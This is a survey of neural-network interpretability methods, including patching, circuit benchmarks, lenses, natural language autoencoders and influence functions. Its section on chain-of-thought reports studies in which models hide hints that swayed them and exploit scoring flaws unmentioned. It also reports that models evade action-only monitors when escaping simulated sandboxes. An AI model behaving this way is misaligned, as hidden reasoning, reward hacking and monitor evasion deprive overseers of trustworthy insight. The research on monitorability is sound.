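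A tiny transformer with a known algorithm shows why no single type of ablation is correct. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Patching, which swaps in an activation from another input, leaves this information intact, while zero ablation destroys it, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automatic search methods based on patching recovered the circuit perfectly when the answer key also assumed patching. They had seemed to make mistakes on this model only because an earlier key assumed zero ablation.

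Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that determines whether the model outputs a name, and mean ablation suits one who assumes that it will.

### Patches that create abnormal states

Zeroing an activation or adding noise to it can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Swapping in activations from real inputs reduces this risk, but the network can still end up with a combination of activations that never occurs naturally.

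Patching along a direction can even connect parts of a network that are normally unrelated. Suppose unit a is 1 when an animal wears a collar but has no effect on the output, while unit b would raise the output one for one but is always 0. A researcher patches the direction (1, 1) from a picture with a collar, where (a, b) = (1, 0), into one without, where (a, b) = (0, 0). The patch adds half of (1, 1), so both units become 0.5 and the output rises by 0.5. The direction seems to carry information about collars to the output, but neither unit normally does this.

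*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute over such "dormant pathways". Makelov and colleagues warned that these pathways can misrepresent the mechanism, and Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way can still predict and control the model. Both can be right, because it is possible to push a network in a direction that the network never uses itself.

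### Automatic search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. ACDC, an automatic method by Conmy and colleagues, works backwards through the model, ablates each connection in turn, and discards it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Other methods rank the connections by attribution patching. Others learn a mask, which is a set of numbers that set how far to switch off each connection. They train the mask to remove as many connections as possible while keeping the output the same.

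Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on the same models and tasks. For a circuit C, they compute

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m measures the model's preference between the answers to the clean and altered inputs, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. They calculate f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and report the area between the resulting curve and 1. Zero is a perfect score.

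| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| The same, averaging gradients between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

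On Qwen, exact patching did much worse than its approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, and these effects may not add up to the effect of removing many connections together.

Reproducing a behaviour is also easier than finding the connections that produce it. The benchmark includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. Each method ranks the model's connections, and its score is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking at 0.44.

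*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several search methods, and another discarded connections whose effect was positive on some samples and negative on others. Both approaches matched or slightly beat the best earlier results on several tasks. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, the second team's method scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

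MIB also tests whether researchers can locate a specific step in a calculation. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, replacing its carry value with the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. With distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap, Llama 3.1 gave the expected answer in 65% of cases at the best layer. In the other 35%, the search may have missed part of the carry, or the model may not add this way. Across the benchmark's tasks, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons for locating such steps.

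### Attribution graphs

The circuits so far consist of whole heads and layers, which may do several jobs at once. A transcoder replaces an MLP block with something more readable. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, compute it from the block's input x as

z = top-k(W_e x + b_e) and MLP(x) ≈ W_d z + b_d,

where top-k keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is a candidate feature. Because a transcoder, unlike a sparse autoencoder, imitates the step from the block's input to its output, researchers can use it to follow how one feature affects another.

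In 2025 Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP blocks, to trace individual answers by its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, the method keeps the attention patterns from the real run and adds correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the replacement gives exactly the model's output. It then draws a graph with an edge from feature s to feature t of strength

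A = a_s × ∂a_t/∂a_s,

where a_s and a_t are the features' activations, and prunes it to the features and edges that matter most. This is attribution patching with a replacement value of zero, apart from the sign.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". There is also a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the team replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state on the way to the answer instead of only recalling that Dallas and Austin go together.

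The team estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The correction terms can hide much of the computation. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, a model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks and no correction terms predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time.

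Because a graph keeps the attention patterns fixed, it also can't explain why a head attended to the tokens it did. That was most of what needed explaining in the circuit for names, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing which tokens the name movers attend to.

### Circuits in vision transformers

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on three vision transformers, including CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Their graph for a picture of a school bus runs from colours and textures to wheels and windows, and then to features for "working vehicle" and "school bus".

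Chen and colleagues also built graphs that describe a model in general rather than its response to one picture. The strength of a link between two features is their connection in the transcoder's weights multiplied by how often they are active together. For each of 50 classes, the team replaced the values of the ten most strongly linked features with their averages. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while ablating random features did no harm. Choosing features by weights alone or by co-activation alone lowered accuracy only to 48% or 50%, so the links reflect more than which features tend to occur together. These tests show that the features matter, but they don't show that the features act through the links in the graph. Chen and colleagues say that their general graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

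In another test, the team used graphs for single pictures to correct a bird classifier that relied on the background. They compared the circuits for birds over water and over land, and ablated the features that appeared in only one of them. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Ablating the same number of random active features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%. The correction needed training pictures sorted by background, so someone had to know beforehand that the classifier relied on the background.

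Ding and colleagues studied how CLIP recognises abstract ideas in icons. One icon for "angry" shows a face and a fire. In their account, early features respond to colours and simple shapes, while later ones respond to things like fire and raise the score for "angry". They tested the circuits by adding noise to the features on the strongest paths. Strong noise on features that carried half of the circuit's measured flow cut the probability of the right concept to about a seventh, while the same noise on random features had a far smaller effect. Keeping only the circuit and the most active 3–4% of the features outside it nearly restored the original score.

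The features' names are less certain than their effects. A language model listed what each icon contained, and the team named features by how well their activations matched these lists. For any one icon, a feature could be named only after something on the language model's list, so the names couldn't show that CLIP was responding to something unexpected. Ding and colleagues describe the circuits as useful approximations, not exhaustive accounts.

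### Many circuits for one behaviour

If a network computes the same answer by two parallel routes, a circuit containing either route will reproduce its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues measured how common this ambiguity is in networks small enough for them to check every circuit. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by separately detecting each of the two input combinations that give 1.

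They found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 535.8 different ways to assign logical operations to a circuit's neurons. A stricter test had the same problem. The researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that respond to swapped values exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found matches for both algorithms, in 159 different placements altogether.

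The ambiguity grew with network size. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The number fell when a network had to learn several logical operations at once, which gives some reason to hope that large models, which perform many tasks, are less ambiguous. But the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can count all the valid circuits in a language model.

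Méloux and colleagues consider whether a circuit needs to be unique. Having several good circuits may do no harm if researchers only use them to predict or control a model. It becomes a problem when researchers present one of them as the way the network computes its answer. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem, because a slightly larger one may describe an entirely different algorithm.

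### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a researcher who knows where a model stores a fact should edit the model there. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of patching that runs in the opposite direction. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", which in their example lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability returned.

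They compared these results with the success of ROME, a method that writes a new, false fact into the weights of one layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

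The 0.1% may make tracing look worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. The experiment does show that edits succeed where tracing finds little sign of the fact. The wolf detector suggests how this can happen. Patching points to h1 as the unit that carries information about snow, but changing the constant in y = 1 − h1 can lower the wolf score without changing h1.

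Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with noise added to the subject and the true fact as the target. Edit success was now related to the tracing results, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using those results to choose the layer.

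## Can a network's inner state be put into words?

A researcher using a probe has to decide beforehand which property to look for, and tracing a circuit is slow. Turning an activation directly into words would be easier. A language model already has a step that converts a vector into scores for words, and the simplest methods apply that step to earlier layers. More elaborate methods train a second model to write descriptions of activations. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to explain the answer without any extra tool.

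### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding, the matrix W_U that normally reads only the last layer's vector, to an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ),

where norm is the model's final rescaling step. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the layers after ℓ added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers shown, the top tokens were tentative completions such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

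The logit lens works best near the end of the model, where the residual stream already contains most of what the output step will read. An earlier layer may store a concept along a direction that the output step reads as something else. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and W_U scores "spider" by the first and "table" by the second. An early layer stores the concept of a spider as (0, 3), and later layers swap the two numbers. At that early layer, the logit lens gives "table" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0, although the model will go on to output "spider". To interpret the early layer correctly, a researcher needs to know what the later layers do to its numbers.

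### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that estimates this from cause and effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer ℓ and a token position t.
2. Compute how a small change in each number of the activation there would change each number of the final layer's vector, both at t and at every later position t′. This table of gradients is a Jacobian matrix.
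3. Average the tables over positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble the model's training text.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t,

and the readout is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

In the two-number example, J_ℓ is the matrix that swaps the numbers, so the lens correctly gives "spider" a score of 3. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves its input unchanged.

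The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from the use of a concept in one context. In a question about legs, a slight push along the spider direction might mainly raise the probability of "eight", while in a text about gardens it might raise that of "web". Averaged over many texts, the push makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. However, if a direction raises a word's probability in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is zero and the lens does not detect the effect.

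Later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before using it. It may retrieve "basketball" when it processes "Michael Jordan", even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. An older method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer early instead of the intermediate steps.

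On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, well before the logit lens showed anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues' own examples come mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then, in later layers, to "seven". In the last layers it changed to "edly", the next piece of the word.

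### Swapping a silent concept

Like a probe, the lens may find concepts that don't affect the network's answer, so Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by swapping concepts. The lens assigns each token its own direction at each layer. The researchers measured how much of an activation lay along the directions for two tokens, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If the amounts for "spider" and "ant" were 4 and 0.5, they became 0.5 and 4.

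This changed the model's answer to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer, and when they swapped it with "rugby", the model named rugby.

Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step typically took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which is good evidence that the model uses "spider" to find the number. If the "spider" direction already contained some of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

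Swapping one concept can also change several kinds of answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in response to three different prompts. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were more common where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout.

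To check whether the lens had found anything special, the team averaged activations to get directions for the intermediate concepts without using it. They split each direction into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce, usually 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they kept the remainder from affecting the lens directions further on, swapping it changed the answer in 6% of trials.

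### What the lens leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so the readout alone could not show which tasks depended on "Spanish".

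Conversely, a model sometimes uses information that the readout doesn't show. To break lines at the right width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. While one model did this, no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked it for the length of a line. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties then changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same change didn't move the line breaks.

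In a broader test, the team removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token in a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this test cut accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. The directions active at any one time account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations, so they seem to matter a lot for some tasks but very little for much of what the model does.

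The researchers acknowledge several limits:

- The lens has a direction only for concepts that are a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in text the model reads, appears as two separate words.
- A list of words doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts.
- Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and they don't know whether this is noise or content they can't recognise.
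- The first third of the layers gives little but noise, which could be a fact about the model or a fault of the lens.

They also do not claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model, because well-practised bad behaviour might bypass these directions, just as the line breaks do.

### Outside commentaries and open models

The experiments in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) were inspired by the global workspace theory of the brain, in which a small shared store makes information available to many specialised processes. That theory is about conscious access, but the paper states that none of the results show whether Claude is conscious.

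In a commentary by outside experts that Anthropic invited, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the lens overstates how much the model represents at once, because several of the roughly 25 directions it finds active at a time may describe one object. They therefore asked for tests of whether concepts compete for a place in the workspace. In an experiment with lists of unrelated words, the readouts from all layers together contained about six of the words read so far at any one time, and those from any single layer contained only one or two.

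Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful access to it. He expects the lens to miss things and raise many false alarms, so he would use it to generate hypotheses more than to confirm them. He also doubts some of the interventions that involve longer answers. Suppressing words such as "fake" and "test" makes the model less likely to write them, and this alone could change what it does next, whatever it had recognised beforehand.

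Nanda's team tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, averaging over only 25 short prompts. They reproduced the results on multilingual questions and several other findings, though often with weaker effects. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the sceptic's objection remains unanswered for that model. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris have closely related directions. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and he thinks experimental error or the model's weaker abilities may be the reason.

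*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a clearer failure on a much older and smaller model. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and increasing the number of text sequences from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and don't know whether small ones are organised the same way, so this failure limits where the lens applies more than it contradicts their results.

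Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours directions along which a small disturbance grows coherently as it passes through the model. In open models, the lens found such directions better than standard alternatives did. The researchers take no position on whether these directions form a workspace.

The lens also hides how long an effect lasts, because it averages over all later positions. In *J-space, open models*, Elie split the effect by distance in six open models and found that at most a quarter of a push's effect on the current token reached the next one. Elie had an AI agent design and run most of these experiments and describes them as "vibe coded", so they are weak evidence until someone repeats them.

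### Better lenses

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation to change how gradients pass back through the network. The resulting readouts in early layers are clearer and sometimes include relevant concepts that the J-lens misses. This suggests at least some of the noise in the J-lens's early-layer readouts came from the lens rather than the model.

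Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) presented the J++ lens, which adopts this change and adds others. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, although some positions have very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. A filter then removes spurious tokens.

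The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They present it as a preliminary result. It still gives a list of single tokens, so it cannot produce a sentence such as "the user is probably joking".

### Models that describe activations

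Researchers use language models to describe activations in sentences. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training. A researcher takes an activation from one run and patches it into a second prompt designed to make the model name it, such as the repeated-word pattern "cat → cat, hello → hello, x →", with the activation inserted at x. If the model continues with "Paris", the activation presumably carried something about Paris. Barez and colleagues class this as using the model to explain its own intermediate representations.

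A model isn't trained to read activations in this way, so in LatentQA, also from 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a copy of the model to answer questions about them. For example, they could tell a model to talk like a pirate, record its activations as it handled a request, and ask the copy how the assistant would speak. The copy received the activations but not the instruction, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had written the instruction.

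Activation Oracles, from 2025, extend this approach to a wider range of questions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle as a lightly fine-tuned version of the model that takes activations and a question in ordinary language in its prompt. A researcher can ask it anything, and it will reply fluently even when nobody has a correct answer to train on.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a describer without knowing the right answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of them language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training minimises

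average of 1 − cos(AR(z), h),

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation and cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The loss is 0 if they point in exactly the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Someone has to name an SAE's dictionary entries after training, but an NLA's compressed form is already English.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the verbaliser and the reconstructor first learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. Skipping this stage made training unstable. Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. In a Qwen3-8B version tested in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbaliser wrote eight descriptions of each activation, and training favoured the ones that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation best.

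### Is the description invented?

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. If the verbaliser writes "a passage about harbours" whenever an activation represents anger, and the reconstructor learns to turn "harbours" back into that activation, the loss is 0 even though the description is false. Systems that learn to communicate with each other can develop private codes like this, which is why *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* studies NLAs as a case of emergent communication. Penalising drift from the verbaliser's earlier writing style makes such codes less likely, but it doesn't reward true descriptions.

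A description can also contain claims that the reconstructor ignores. If the verbaliser writes "a passage about greyhounds, by a worried owner" and the reconstructor uses only "greyhounds", training doesn't penalise an invented owner. A researcher could delete "by a worried owner" and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. A worse reconstruction would show only that the phrase helps to identify the activation.

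The first stage of training teaches the verbaliser to summarise the text the model has read. Much of an activation does reflect that text, so a description can be right about the passage without explaining what the model is about to do with it.

Researchers tested how much this first stage affects the truth of the descriptions by training some NLAs from Claude's normal guesses and others from deliberately bad ones. They measured the share of descriptions that were true of the text, such as one that says a passage about greyhounds is about dogs. During reinforcement learning, this share rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the NLAs that started from bad guesses, and fell from 21% to 7.6% in those that started from normal ones. If the same holds for larger systems, the truth in the descriptions comes mainly from the guesses, not from the search for a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues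 found that descriptions became more informative during training, but a description can become more useful to the reconstructor while containing more false statements.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* asked Qwen3-8B to identify which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. Qwen was given either the essay or descriptions of four to eight of the model's activations as it read the essay. The study repeated this for other hidden attributes and worded the request in 32 ways. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost every wording.

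Pure invention would not easily explain this, because the verbaliser receives only activations and the correct answers are known. But the verbaliser is itself a language model and may have inferred the native language from traces in the activations, just as a large probe can compute part of its answer itself. The result therefore doesn't show that the original model had already worked out the language.

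*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds and subtracts activations and uses a verbaliser to describe the results. A familiar example of such arithmetic is "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which gives something close to "queen". The descriptions changed systematically with the arithmetic, so they depend on the activations and not only on the verbaliser's habits. The study also found that a natural language autoencoder for one model reconstructs the activations of lightly fine-tuned versions almost as well. Because this measure of reconstruction is an average, it could still hide a poor description of what fine-tuning changed.

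If the J-lens shows "fake" and an NLA independently describes a staged situation, the description is less likely to be invented. Nanda considers such agreement only modest support, because both methods rely on how the model represents words. A swap like the one from spider to ant gives stronger evidence, since it tests whether changing the described concept changes the answer. Researchers can test a verbaliser's claim the same way once they have found a direction for it.

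### What a model writes before it answers

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before giving an answer. A reader can follow it without access to the activations. In some cases the model clearly uses this text to reach its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions, the model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. The text seems to hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise keep in its activations.

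The text a model writes may be useful and still leave out what decided its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by adding a bias to multiple-choice prompts, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always A. Such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on 13 kinds of task. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong option, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

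In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the idea with models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

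The team also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These experiments are strong evidence because the researchers know what changed the answer, but they don't show that written reasoning is generally useless for monitoring. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out intermediate steps. Nanda argues that written reasoning is therefore most informative on the hardest tasks, and that it will become less informative as models do more steps internally.

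In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight might deteriorate. In November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured part of this problem in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If so, developers can't expect to avoid the problem just by being careful in the later stages, where models learn to write out their reasoning.

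In December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. A monitor that also reads the reasoning has more evidence, but only if the model writes down what matters. According to the institute, other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

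## Which training examples produced the behaviour?

Training-data attribution traces a network's behaviour back to the examples it learned from, whereas attribution to inputs or internal parts takes the trained network as given. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how a prediction would have changed if one example had been missing from the training set.

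Knowing which training examples produced a behaviour reveals little about how the network computes it. Suppose someone trained the wolf detector on pictures of wolves in snow without collars, and of dogs wearing collars where there was no snow. Removing the wolf pictures from the training set would lower the score of a new wolf in snow, so those pictures contributed to the prediction. This would be true whether the network had learned to look for snow or for bare necks.

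### The influence function

The direct test is to remove an example and train again, but that takes a new training run for every example. Koh and Liang instead calculate what would happen if an example z counted slightly more in training. The loss on a test example, which measures the network's error there, then changes at the rate

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradients here are with respect to the network's weights, not its input. Removing one of n examples reduces its importance by 1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I/n. If the loss is predicted to rise, the example helped with the prediction. Some papers, such as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), reverse the sign so that a positive score means a helpful example.

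The formula has three factors:

- **The training gradient, ∇L(z),** shows how hard the example pulls on the weights, and in which direction. An example that the network fits perfectly doesn't pull at all, while outliers and wrongly labelled examples pull hard.
- **The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹,** shows how far the weights give way. H holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves upwards as the weights move. If the curvature in some direction is a tenth as large, the same pull moves the weights ten times as far.
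- **The test gradient, ∇L(z_test),** shows how much that movement matters for the test example.

Koh and Liang used a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s to check whether the middle factor was necessary. When they left it out, every training picture of a 7 seemed to help the classifier on a test picture of a 7, but including it showed that many of them were harmful.

They also tried the method on a fault they had planted. They removed 20 of the 24 children from a dataset of diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital soon after discharge. A model trained on the remaining data to predict such returns was wrong about many other children. For one of these mistakes, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 inputs had larger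 coefficients than the input that marked a patient as a child.

### A model with one number

The formula is an approximation, and a model with one parameter, θ, shows where it is inaccurate. The model's loss on a data point x is ½(x − θ)². Training on 0, 0 and 3 sets θ to their average, 1. The loss on a test point at 3 is then 2.

The training point at 3 and the test point both have a gradient of θ − 3 = −2, and H is 1. So I = −(−2)(1)(−2) = −4, and the formula predicts that removing the 3 raises the test loss by 4/3, or about 1.33. Retraining on the two remaining points gives θ = 0, which raises the test loss by 2.5, to 4.5.

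The prediction is too low for two reasons. First, the formula uses the curvature of the loss with all three points in place, but removing one reduces the curvature by a third. As a result, the formula moves θ from 1 to only 0.33, instead of to 0. Dividing by the remaining curvature, 2/3, corrects this and raises the prediction to 2. Second, the formula treats the test loss as a straight line, but the loss gets steeper as θ moves away from 3. This accounts for the remaining 0.5.

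Both errors almost disappear when each example is a tiny part of the data. With 2,000 zeros and 1,000 threes, the model again learns 1, and the formula predicts the effect of removing a single 3 to within 0.05%. But the predictions for all 1,000 threes add up to 1.33, while removing them all raises the loss by 2.5, just as before. Koh and Liang leave open how to handle such large changes, for example removing every patient from one hospital.

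### Predictions against retraining

A deep network's loss doesn't have a single minimum that retraining is sure to find. Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression, a simple classifier. For a convolutional network with only 2,616 weights, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the comparison on larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For a chosen test image, they removed each of the 40 most influential training images in turn, each time continuing training from the existing weights. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss.

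| Network | Digits, test picture with the highest loss | Digits, test picture with median loss | CIFAR-10, test picture with the highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The estimates were mostly worse in deeper networks, and also depended on the test picture and on weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training pictures, the correlations for two test pictures were below 0.15.

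The ImageNet result may reflect the test as much as the method. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes over all the pictures, the loss on one test picture fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training pictures. They suggest removing groups of examples to get a more reliable comparison. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments, including the validation procedures.

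Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that influence functions estimate a local change to the finished network rather than the result of retraining it. The functions estimate how the network's weights would move if one example counted for more, with a penalty for changing either the weights or the predictions on the training data. This version doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it replaces H with G + λI, where G is a simplified Hessian and λ is a positive number that guarantees an inverse. Its estimates match the local change well, but that doesn't show what the network would have learned without the example.

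### Influence in language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied this version to language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. G has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to invert directly. They treated each layer separately and built its part of G from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this requires storing about two million numbers instead of a trillion. The method, called EK-FAC, was about as accurate as a much slower standard method when judged by the local response. Comparing it with retraining would have taken too much computation.

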